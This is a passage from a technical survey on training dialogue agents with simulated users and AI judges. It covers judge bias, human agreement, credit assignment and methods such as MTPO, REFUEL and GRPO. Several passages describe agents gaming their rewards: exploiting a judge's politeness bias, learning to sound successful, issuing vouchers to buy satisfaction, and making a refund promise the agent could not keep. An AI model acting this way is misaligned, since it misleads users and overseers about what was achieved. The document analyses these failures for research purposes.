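Without the politeness bonus, the successful conversation would win 76% of the time with one score per conversation and 99% of the time with an average of ten. With the bonus, averaging more scores only makes the wrong result more certain. A bonus that every conversation received equally would do no harm in a comparison. Biases are dangerous when they depend on something the agent can change, because training will then change it to raise the score.

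Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and still got 27 of 87 close pairs wrong, as many as the best single judge. The judges mostly made mistakes on the same pairs.

Judges may also favour their own family of models. In the same study, Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, but the gap was 0.75 points wider, on a seven-point scale, for agents running on Claude models than for other agents. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, though it could also be that GPT-5.5 scored the Claude agents unusually low. Dou and colleagues, by contrast, tested five older models as raters and found no sign that any of them favoured its own work. The risk of this bias is greatest when the same model is both agent and judge, since training could then reward phrases typical of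 that model.

### How well AI verdicts match people's

Early evidence came from single replies. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues trained one summarising model on AI preferences and another on human preferences. People preferred each model's summaries to those of the model it started from in roughly 70% of comparisons, so AI labels seemed to work about as well as human ones.

Whole conversations give a mixed picture. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use tools over several turns, reports agreement using Cohen's kappa:

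κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

For task success, agreement between the judge and people, corrected for chance, was κ = 0.68. This would mean agreeing on 84% of conversations if both passed half of them. For dialogue quality, a version of κ that counts near misses as partial agreement was only 0.53. Quality is also a poor substitute for success, because ranking the agents by rubric score gave a very different order from ranking them by completed tasks (a correlation of 0.23).

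In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and two AI judges decided which of two conversations would satisfy the user more. The judges agreed with people 59% of the time, while people agreed with each other only 47% of the time. When people are inconsistent, a consistent judge can easily agree with them more often than they agree with each other. For example, if each person independently picks the majority's choice 75% of the time, two people agree 62.5% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with each of them 75% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns, based on programming tasks, that pooling the labels of people who disagree often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass humans. In the dialogue study, the two judges also called ties in only 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs, whereas people did so in 22% of their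 ratings.

Even perfect agreement with human raters is not enough if they judge the wrong thing. Opus 4.8's satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with those of Bodhwani and colleagues' human panel, about as high as the correlation between the panel's own members, but neither the model's ratings nor the panel's predicted success. Users can be short-sighted about their own conversations too, and a model that imitates them closely will make the same mistakes. According to Bodhwani and colleagues, students rated 31 of Dou and colleagues' tutoring conversations at least 8 out of 10, yet 12 of those ended with a wrong answer.

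### Asking the simulated user

The simulated user can also rate the agent, which removes the need for a separate judge. *Search-Based Interaction For Conversation Recommendation via Generative Reward Model Based Simulated User* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does this for film recommendations. Its simulated user answers "Yes" or "No" to each suggested film, and the film's score is the probability the model gives to a particular answer, such as "Yes". The program averages these scores over the list, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for "Yes" would give 0.6. This average is more informative than a count of acceptances, but it still relies on the model's estimate of what the user wants.

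Language models that role-play users tend to give high marks. Zhou and colleagues compared their ratings with those of people who had used the agent, and found that GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness by 55%.

The user's messages are another source of feedback, but dissatisfied people often don't complain. Someone who asks for funny tweets about the ocean and gets generic jokes may just send the request again. A judge that looks only for complaints will miss this. But if it treats every repeated request as a complaint, it will penalise the agent when the user is only refining the request.

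Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, therefore trained simulated users to write down a hidden assessment before each message. The paper, from October 2026, calls this a latent evaluation state. It has five parts:

- a private thought about the assistant's reply, such as "It ignored my instruction to use awk";
- whether the assistant followed the instruction (yes, no or partially);
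- a rating from 1 to 5;
- the reaction that the next message will show (critique, praise or neutral);
- a summary of any critique or praise in two to five words.

The simulator then uses the conversation and this assessment to write its message. In one example, where the user wants a browser extension, the simulator rates the first reply 2 because the assistant misunderstood the set-up, but writes only "try something different". It rates the second reply 1 and pastes in an error message. It rates the third 5, and the user moves on to the next question. The average rating of 2.7 reflects two failures that the user never described in words.

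To get training data, Naous and colleagues filtered WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, down to about 136,000 conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation up to and including a user's message and inferred what the user had probably thought just before writing it. This produced 238,636 assessments, in which 84.6% of reactions were neutral, 14.2% were critiques and 1.3% were praise. Gemini's input included the user's response, but the simulators, which were fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, were trained to produce the assessment from the assistant's reply alone.

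Nobody asked the WildChat users what they thought, so the ratings in this data are Gemini's guesses. They are least certain for neutral messages, which contain few clues. A better test uses Dou and colleagues' 909 conversations, whose users did rate the assistant. Naous and colleagues had each simulator rate every turn of these conversations, averaged the ratings and computed the correlation with the user's own rating:

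| Size of Gemma 3 | Prompted to act as the user | Trained with evaluation states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Versions built on Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Prompted models generally improved with size while the trained ones stayed near 0.4, so a much larger prompted model might do as well as a trained one.

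A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the ranking of conversations. The 0.77 that Dou and colleagues reported for tutoring compares group averages, in which individual errors largely cancel out. Training gives each conversation its own reward, so the 0.4 is more relevant. Some of the disagreement is probably unavoidable, since when two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 56% of cases.

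The written thoughts seem to improve the simulator's messages more than its ratings. A 12-billion-parameter version that produced only the rating correlated slightly better with Gemini's ratings than the full version did (0.45 against 0.43), but its messages were less like those of real users. The hidden assessment also made simulators less likely to complain. The smallest simulator with this assessment criticised the assistant in 55% of the cases where the real user had done so, compared with 59% for a simulator fine-tuned on messages alone and 42% for a prompted one.

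Naous and colleagues then used the ratings as rewards to train a small assistant in three-turn conversations. They tested it on a separate set of tasks, and Gemini checked which of the listed requirements each answer met.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | User's own rating | 40.5% |
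| With evaluation states | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| With evaluation states | User's own rating | 41.4% |

All four combinations helped about equally, which suggests that the more accurate ratings mattered little here. The clear advantage of using the user's own rating was that training took less than half the computation without the separate judge, a 14-billion-parameter model. A smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, was not a good alternative, because assistants trained with it reached only 33 to 35%.

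### Satisfied customers on a voucher budget

Gao and colleagues, who work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, trained an agent to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food, using ratings from a simulated customer. In their system, InteractCS-RL, a Qwen model plays customers whose profiles come from real service conversations. Some customers insist on a full refund, while others only want the restaurant to hear their complaint. With each message, the simulated customer also outputs a satisfaction rating and whether the conversation is over.

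Satisfaction alone would be a risky reward, since the agent could buy it with vouchers. The reward for each agent turn is therefore

final satisfaction + score for the turn − λ · voucher

A second language model scores the turn by marking it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several principles, such as empathy and following company rules. "Voucher" is 1 if the agent issues one in that turn and 0 otherwise. The program raises the penalty λ when the agent issues vouchers in more than 30% of conversations, and lowers it when the rate is below 30%.

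| Agent, tested on the harder mix of customers | Satisfaction (1–5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 1.88 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after imitating good conversations | 2.15 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 28% |

A different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customers in the test, so the agent's improvement carried over to a simulator it hadn't trained with. But the satisfaction is still simulated, and 3.05 is only the middle of the scale. The τ²-bench results are useful because the benchmark's reward doesn't depend on satisfaction. The trained agent solved 28% of its airline tasks, compared with 16% before training and 20% after imitation.

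These scores can be high even when the agent makes a promise it cannot keep. In one published conversation, a customer demands a refund but refuses to send photos. The agent eventually promises to "initiate the refund process immediately", although it could only reply or issue a voucher. The simulated customer gave 2 out of 5, but the judge that evaluated the agent's logic gave 12 out of 12. Checking whether a refund had been made would have exposed the empty promise.

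### Where a few human labels help most

A developer who can't pay people to judge every conversation can still have them judge a few hundred. The simplest use of these labels is to correct the judge's average. Suppose people find that the judge passes 90% of the real successes and 30% of the real failures. If the judge then passes 60% of a large set of new conversations, the true success rate is

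(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind and shows that, if the judge is accurate enough, the corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines human and AI labels in the same way to evaluate search results. It uses the human labels to measure the judge's bias and a large number of AI labels to reduce random error.

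The correction can go out of date during training. Suppose the agent learns to sound more successful, so that the judge now passes 50% of failures and 70% of all conversations. The true success rate is still (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 50%, but a developer who used the old figures would calculate 67% and wrongly conclude that the agent had improved. Training also needs a reward for each conversation, and the correction doesn't identify which ones the judge got wrong.

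Züfle and colleagues tested a way to put different judges on a common scale. A new judge scores 32 conversations that people have already rated, and each of its later scores is converted by

adjusted score = μₕ + (σₕ / σⱼ) · (score − μⱼ)

where μₕ and σₕ are the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings of those conversations, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the same for the judge. The human ratings have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge averages 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, its score of 7.5 becomes 0.879. On other conversations from the same collection, this reduced the average distance between the judges' and people's score distributions by about 30%. On the flight calls, which played no part in the calibration, it reduced the distance between the judges' overall scores by 80%. This helps when a program uses a fixed threshold for success or adds the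 score to other rewards. It can't correct a wrong ranking, because the higher of two scores remains higher after the conversion.

To correct rankings, people have to look at the cases that are hardest for the judge. Bodhwani and colleagues first used human ratings to adjust the judge for each type of customer. This raised its correlation with actual success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but to only 0.68 on types of customer left out of that data. Letting the judge abstain worked better. When it left pairs of agents unranked because their scores were too close to distinguish from noise, its error rate on the remaining close pairs fell from 31% to 15%. The developer can use the human labels on the unranked pairs.

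Disagreement between judges is another way to find difficult cases. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the two judges chose the same conversation in 74% of pairs. In those pairs, they matched 83% of the human choices that weren't ties. Sending only the other 26% to people would reduce the human work by about three quarters, but it would miss errors that both judges make. *Metric Match* (2026) also uses the verdicts of several models, rather than random sampling, to choose what people should label. *DIAL* (2026) combines up to 21 judges, corrects for their position bias, and updates their consensus with 60 to 300 human comparisons, depending on the dataset. The update helped more when there were fewer AI verdicts. When there were many, a version that relied more on the judges' consensus was competitive.

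## How one verdict on a conversation trains many turns

The verdict on a conversation is usually a single number, but the agent may have written five or ten messages. Deciding which of those messages training should make more likely is known as the credit assignment problem.

### One question among five turns

In this invented conversation, the travel agent serves a customer who likes walking:

| Turn | The agent's message |
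|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the customer prefers beaches or hills |
| 2 | Asks for the dates |
| 3 | Remarks that Portugal is lovely in May |
| 4 | Proposes a walking holiday, which the customer accepts |
| 5 | Confirms the booking |

The reward is 1 because the customer accepted the plan. The question in turn 1 led to that result, since the agent would otherwise have guessed beaches and this customer would have refused. But the reward doesn't identify which turn mattered, and discounting gives the question less credit than the confirmation in turn 5. If the reward arrives after turn 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the return is 1 for the confirmation and only 0.66 for the question.

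An agent can still learn the question's value from many conversations, because the question appears more often in the successful ones. Suppose customers accept 80% of plans when the agent has asked and 45% when it has guessed, and that it asks half the time. The remark about May also appears half the time but has no effect. If four conversations contain the remark and four don't, the two groups' success rates will typically differ by about 34 percentage points by chance. The question's effect is 35 points, so the agent can't reliably distinguish a useful question from small talk after eight conversations. With 800 conversations, the typical chance difference falls to 3.4 points.

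Longer conversations make it harder to work out which turns affected the verdict, because more of them might have mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3. If training uses only the final outcome, the dozens of correct actions that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake.

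### Learning from which conversation was better

Lang and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), starts from comparisons between two complete conversations. Later papers often cite it as Shani et al., after the first author of the published version, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (2024).

Ordinary RLHF would turn the comparisons into scores, which assumes that if judges usually prefer conversation A to B and B to C, they also usually prefer A to C. But judges might prefer one teaching style to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no set of scores would fit those preferences. MTPO instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is known in game theory as a Nash equilibrium.

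The policy approaches the equilibrium by competing with itself. It holds two conversations on the same topic, and a preference model estimates the probability that the first is better. In its basic form, the update is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y))

Here x is the transcript so far, y is a possible reply, π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model. Q(x, y) is the probability that a conversation that continues with y will beat a fresh conversation by the current policy, minus a KL penalty. The step size is η, and α sets how strongly the update pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Suppose α is zero, η is 2 and there are two equally likely replies. If one leads to a win 60% of the time and the other 40%, the update raises the probability of the first from 50% to about 60%.

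Q compares the conversation with one restarted from the beginning, not with other ways to continue from the same point. A teacher who has already bored the student therefore gets little credit for the best available recovery if restarting would usually go better. The update still favours that recovery over worse replies at the same point.

To estimate the value of each turn, MTPO trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the final result from the transcript so far. A turn's credit is roughly the change in this prediction. In the travel example, with its simpler reward of 0 or 1, a perfect critic would predict 0.625 at the start, because the agent asks the question half the time. After the question it would predict 0.80, so the question gets a credit of 0.175. The remark about May leaves the prediction at 0.80 and gets none. Real critics make errors, particularly early in training,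 and these directly cause errors in the credit.

Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium if the program can adjust the probability of every reply in every state separately. A language model can't do this because each of its parameters affects many replies. The version they trained also leaves out a term that keeps each update small. The proof therefore supports the idea but doesn't guarantee that the trained model reaches the equilibrium.

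They tested it on a task they call Education Dialogue. A teacher explains a topic to a student who may prefer, say, discussions to lectures, and the teacher has to find this out. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations, from which two small T5 models learned to play the teacher and the student. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences and judged the final comparisons. The table shows how often it preferred each trained teacher, with 770 million parameters, over the alternatives:

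| Teacher | Against imitation only | Against single-turn RLHF | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF | 79% | – | 45% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 84% | 55% | – |
| MTPO | 91% | 72% | 71% |

The MTPO figures are for a variant that competes against a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Lang and colleagues suspect that the blend helps because its conversations are more varied, which makes comparisons between them more informative.

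Judging whole conversations gave multi-turn RLHF only a small advantage over single-turn RLHF here, although it won 82% of the time when the teacher had 3 billion parameters. In another test, the program made the single-turn labels reflect later turns by continuing the conversation after each of two candidate replies and comparing the endings. MTPO still won 63% of the time against RLHF with these labels, according to a smaller judge. Lang and colleagues point out that such labels describe how the old policy would have continued, and become inaccurate as training changes the policy.

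Lang and colleagues also trained their simulated car dealer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the sale price as its reward, reached an average score of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 using only which of two conversations was better, so it lost little by not knowing the size of the difference. When MTPO and multi-turn RLHF both learned from a fixed set of preferences, MTPO scored 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF 53.2.

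No people took part in either test. In Education Dialogue, the judge's instructions listed clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation as criteria, but not whether the student had understood the topic. The results show that MTPO is good at producing lessons that Gemini Ultra judges to be good, which was Lang and colleagues' stated aim, but they provide little evidence about learning.

### Branching from the same moment

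A more direct way to find out whether a question mattered is to repeat the conversation without it. A program can do this with a simulated user by giving it the same transcript twice, but not with a person, who remembers the first attempt.

REFUEL, the method in Gao and colleagues' *Regressing the Relative Future*, uses this idea. The policy talks with a simulated user, and the program picks a turn at random. It returns to that turn, has the policy write a different reply, and continues the new conversation to its end. A reward model scores both conversations. The conversations are identical before the chosen turn, so on average the difference between their scores equals the difference in value between the two replies. CollabLLM also simulates what follows a reply, but scores each reply using only that reply's continuations.

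Training then adjusts the policy so that

(1/η) · [log(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x) / π_old(y′ | x))] ≈ r − r′

where y and y′ are the two replies, r and r′ are the scores of the conversations that followed, and π_old is the policy that held them. The left side measures how much more the policy has moved towards y than towards y′. In the travel example, a pair that branches at turn 1 gives a difference of 1, 0 or −1, depending on which customers accept. Over many pairs, the average is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. With η = 1, an ideal update multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.35, or 1.42, which raises the probability of the question from 50% to 59%. A branch at turn 3 gives an average difference of zero, so the remark about May becomes no more likely.

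This needs no critic, and it avoids covariate shift because the policy writes all the earlier turns itself. Gao and colleagues tested how much that matters. Their agent was Llama-3-8B, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the user in chats of up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the trained agent's conversations with the starting model's, using 500 test prompts. The table gives the trained agent's win rate, averaged over the five turns:

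| | Trains only the last turn | Trains any turn, using the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns from existing data | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Earlier turns from the current policy | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

All four versions use the same kind of regression. Each change adds two or three points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 500 prompts, but the five-point gain from both together is more convincing.

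REFUEL's advantage also grew during the conversation. It won 55% of comparisons at the first turn and 59% at the fifth, while the version in the top left of the table fell from 60% to 48%. Gao and colleagues emphasise that their small model did better than the untrained 70B model at the fourth and fifth turns. Over all five turns, though, the 70B model did better, winning 61% of comparisons.

In another experiment, the user's messages came from existing conversations, so they did not depend on what the agent wrote. REFUEL won 80% of comparisons on one dataset, while the method that trained only the last turn of the policy's own conversations won 73%. The version that trained on turns from anywhere in old conversations won 34%, although it had been slightly better than the starting model in the simulated chats. These results are the paper's strongest evidence for training a policy on its own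 past turns. However, a user who follows a fixed script can't give useful information in response to a clarifying question.

The simulated user had no hidden goal either. It asked follow-up questions about reasoning tasks, and a general reward model scored the conversation's quality. REFUEL's way of assigning credit suits goal-directed agents, but these experiments did not test whether it teaches an agent to find out what a user wants.

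### Conversations that a language model imagined

MTPO and REFUEL both need a simulated user that responds during training. Hong and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-3.5 write complete conversations in advance. They then trained an agent on this fixed collection, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

The "imagination engine" has three steps. GPT-3.5 first lists different kinds of customer, with their tastes, budgets and personalities. It then writes both sides of a conversation with one of these customers, having been told whether the agent succeeds. Finally, it revises the conversation so that the customer doesn't reveal everything at once and ends up in a mood that matches the outcome.

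The agent, a much smaller GPT-2 model, learns the value of each step from the value of the next:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · V(s′)

V(s) ≈ the highest Q(s, a) among the available actions

Here s is the text so far, a is the agent's next token, s′ is the text it will see next, and r is the reward, which is zero until the conversation ends. The final reward therefore propagates back through the conversation.

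This allows the agent to combine parts of different conversations. Suppose the agent asks one customer about hills and beaches, hears "hills", but proposes a beach and fails. Another customer mentions hills without being asked, and accepts when the agent proposes a walking holiday. No conversation shows the agent asking and then using the answer. But if the network treats the two situations as similar, it can learn that the agent has a good plan available once it knows the customer wants hills. The network then gives the question a high value, even though the only conversation containing it failed. Imitating the successful conversation would not teach the agent to ask.

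The danger is that the network overestimates replies that the collection rarely or never contains, and taking the highest value selects these mistakes. Hong and colleagues use an algorithm called ILQL, which keeps the estimates pessimistic. It then chooses tokens by adjusting an ordinary language model's probabilities:

π(a | s) ∝ π_LM(a | s) · exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

With β = 2, a token whose value is 0.35 below the best receives half the weight that it would otherwise have had.

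They tested the agent with 12 people, who each had three conversations with it and three with a prompted GPT-3.5 on each of two tasks. In one task the agent explained a concept from reinforcement learning, and in the other it recommended holiday activities. People gave ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Prompted GPT-3.5 | GPT-2 trained on imagined conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching: accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 |
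| Teaching: overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Holidays: accomplished the task | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Holidays: asked useful questions | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Holidays: overall satisfaction | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5, prompted to gather information, tended to send long questionnaires, while the trained agent asked one question at a time. With 50 simulated customers, the trained agent's messages averaged 43 tokens, compared with 118 for GPT-3.5, and its first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18%. By the end of the conversation, the success rates were almost equal, at 86% and 82%. Hong and colleagues attribute the small gap to the simulated customers stating their wishes too plainly, which made the task easy for both agents.

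These comparisons don't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, since an agent that only imitated the imagined conversations might also have been brief. Hong and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of training on difficult cases, such as a student who overestimates their knowledge. The agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.9 for accomplishing the teaching task, while the agent trained by imitation scored 2.4 and one that imitated only the successful conversations scored 2.1. But the researchers tested only three such situations per task, played the users themselves, chose behaviour missing from the training data, and had the participants rate the transcripts. On the holiday task, reinforcement learning helped the agent recover from complaints but barely improved its questions (2.6 against 2.5).

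The credit is also flawed because the outcome was set before GPT-3.5 wrote the conversation, so the agent's turns did not cause it. GPT-3.5 filled in behaviour that seemed to fit success or failure. If it tends to portray successful agents as polite, the trained agent will learn that politeness causes success, and no customer in training can respond differently.

### Rewriting past conversations with hindsight

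For difficult tasks like persuasion, a language model may not produce a good strategy when it writes a conversation from scratch. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) start from real conversations and improve them afterward. One of their two tasks uses all 1,017 conversations in PersuasionForGood, the charity-donation collection that Yu and colleagues also used for GDP-Zero.

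A language model reads a finished conversation and suggests a better message at some point in it. For example, if the other person later says that charities waste money, the model might replace an earlier emotional story with figures on how the charity spends its donations. A second model continues the conversation from the new message. This model was trained on the real conversations, because models that were only prompted agreed too readily. A third step estimates the resulting donation, using a few real conversations and their donations as examples. The agent then trains with ILQL on the resulting collection, which is five times the size of the original.

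Like REFUEL, the method changes one turn and looks at what follows, but it can use the person's reaction to the old message to choose the new one. The agent won't have this information when it is deployed, so training has to find messages that work well on average for people who have given similar signs so far. Some continuations come from a model trained on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards, so that the rewritten conversations don't all go well.

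Hong and colleagues tested the agent with 15 people, who could donate up to $2 and keep the rest, and in 400 simulated conversations per method:

| Training | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| RL on imagined conversations | $0.52 | $0.64 |
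| RL on rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

With only 15 people, the five-cent difference between the last two methods could easily be due to chance. Donations to the best agent had a standard deviation of $0.75, so even an average over 45 conversations would typically be off by about 11 cents. The 21-cent difference in simulation is statistically clear, but half of the simulated users were unfriendly or sceptical. Hong and colleagues think their agent gained more in simulation because it handles sceptics well. The test with people didn't include enough sceptics or conversations to confirm this.

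The method also needs a reward that a language model can estimate from examples, and prompts that researchers write separately for each task.

### Scoring conversations against a group average

Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek made popular for training models to reason. It needs no critic, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes is typically as large as the policy itself. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average:

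advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four conversations with the same simulated customer earn rewards of 2, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.55.

| Conversation | Reward | Advantage | Credit for each of its turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.57 | −1.57 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| D | 9 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

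Training makes every token the agent wrote in D more likely and every token it wrote in A less likely. If A began with an excellent question and failed because the agent then proposed a plan at twice the customer's budget, the question gets the same −1.57 as the plan. The agent learns nothing from conversation B, even if it contains a very good turn and a very bad one. The customer's messages receive no credit, since the agent didn't write them.

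GRPO also limits how far each update can go. For each token, it maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in conversation D earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely.

Equal credit works on average, because good questions appear more often in above-average conversations than in below-average ones. But it adds the noise seen in the five-turn example, which developers reduce by using more conversations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older methods, because an attempt only has a value relative to the others.

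*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that every advantage is zero when all rewards in a group are the same. With a reward of 0 or 1 and eight conversations per task, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups when the agent succeeds half the time. When it succeeds 90% of the time, 43% of groups have identical rewards and contribute nothing.

Nearly equal rewards cause the opposite problem. Four conversations that a simulated rater scores 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, because GRPO divides by the scores' tiny standard deviation. A 0.2-point difference, which may be only the rater's random error, therefore affects training about as much as the seven-point difference in the first group.

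### Rewarding some turns more than others

If the simulated environment can score progress after each turn, the agent doesn't have to rely on the final reward alone. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ways to use these scores. They built eight environments in which an agent plans travel, persuades someone, solves a riddle or does another task that requires asking questions. Fixed rules award points for progress, and a language model writes the user's replies.

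Their study separates two choices. One is how to score the whole conversation for comparison with the group, and the other is how to distribute credit among its turns. They considered four ways to distribute it. The table applies them to the travel conversation, assuming that the environment awards one point when the customer accepts the plan and that the discount factor is 0.9:

| Turn | Raw reward | Reward-to-go | Exponential mapping | Equal credit |
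|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks: beaches or hills? | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 | same |
| 2. Asks for dates | 0 | 0.81 | 0.5 | same |
| 3. Remarks on May | 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | same |
| 4. Proposes the plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |
| 5. Confirms | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | same |

None of them identifies the decisive question. The raw reward gives that question no credit, and Qian and colleagues found that training on raw rewards quickly collapsed. Reward-to-go is the discounted return from each turn onwards, so it gives the remark about May a higher value than the question only because the remark came later. Exponential mapping rescales each reward to between 0.5 and 1, which gives the question and the remark the same value.

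They compared two ways to score a whole conversation, a plain sum and a discounted sum. If one agent earns its point at turn 2 and another at turn 5, both have a plain sum of 1, but their discounted sums are 0.90 and 0.66. Discounting rewards faster progress and gives GRPO different scores to compare when every conversation in a group eventually succeeds.

Qian and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with eight conversations per task and a larger Qwen3 as the user. GPT-4o played the user in the tests. The scores are averages over all eight environments, three of which the agents had not trained on:

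| Credit per turn | Score of the conversation | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Exponential mapping | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Changing the conversation's score improved both models by about 0.06, but then changing the credit per turn made both slightly worse. A crude rule for dividing credit among turns can therefore be worse than no rule, and Qian and colleagues conclude that useful signals may have to be specific to each environment or learned. The result also varied by task, and in the environment based on τ-bench, the 8B model did best with the plain sum (0.21 against 0.18).

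They also had people play the user in two games where the agent guesses what the user is thinking of. The 8B agent guessed correctly 78% of the time with people and 56% with GPT-4o, because people gave helpful hints where GPT-4o often answered only "yes" or "no". They did not report an untrained model's results with people, so the test doesn't show how much the training contributed.

Other researchers look for more informative signals in the conversation. *EIBench* (2026), which covers emotional support, uses a simulator that updates the user's emotional state after every reply, and rewards turns that improve it. This gives immediate feedback, but a necessary question about a painful subject may make the user feel worse at first. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) branches conversations into a tree and compares replies at the same depth.

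*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) instead compares turns from separate conversations that reached the same situation. Two transcripts are almost never identical, so the agent summarizes each situation, and the program groups turns by these summaries. In the travel example, one group might contain all the turns at which the agent didn't yet know whether the customer wanted beaches or hills. Turns that led to better results than the group's average receive extra credit. This resembles REFUEL's comparison without the branching, but it depends on the summaries including everything important.

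### Turning the user's reaction into coaching

A numerical score can show that a turn was bad, but not what would have been better. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) add written advice in *MIMESIS*. MIMESIS is a simulated user that writes a private thought before each message. It learned this partly from a dataset in which real users reported why they had sent a message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. Its training also covered 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as gradually changing its requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question.

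The agent talks with MIMESIS in the usual way. Afterwards, a coaching model receives the transcript up to one of the agent's replies, the reply itself, and the simulated user's next thought and message. It writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. In the travel example, the note might read, "The customer is worried about money, so ask about the budget before suggesting hotels."

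The program doesn't have the agent write a new reply. It calculates how likely each token of the original reply would have been if the agent had seen the note, and gives the token a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Δ))

Δ is the token's log-probability with the note minus its log-probability without it, and β sets how sensitive the weight is to this difference. Suppose β is 1 and the reply contains the words "budget" and "luxury", each a single token. If the note raises the probability of "budget" from 10% to 40%, its weight is 0.8. If the note lowers the probability of "luxury" from 20% to 5%, its weight is 0.2. A token that the note doesn't affect gets 0.5.

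Training then makes each token more likely in proportion to its weight, in addition to applying the ordinary GRPO update. The coaching makes even "luxury" slightly more likely, so only GRPO can make it less likely. In use, the agent sees neither the notes nor the user's thoughts.

Phan and colleagues trained agents in the UserRL environments and tested them with nine simulated users that had played no part in training:

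| Simulated user in training | Method | Average score | Range across the nine test users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GRPO | 26.1 | 24.5–27.6 |
| MIMESIS | GRPO | 29.5 | 27.2–31.1 |
| MIMESIS | GRPO with coaching | 31.1 | 29.7–32.5 |

Replacing the simulated user added 3.4 points, about twice the 1.6 that coaching added. Coaching helped with all nine test users, but the gain ranged from 0.2 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2.6 with Claude Opus 5.

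The coaching model receives only the user's next reaction, so its notes can't show whether an early question helped three turns later. That information still has to come from GRPO's single verdict on the conversation. The notes also depend on thoughts simulated by MIMESIS, and Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people.

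## Whether agents trained on simulated feedback do better with real people

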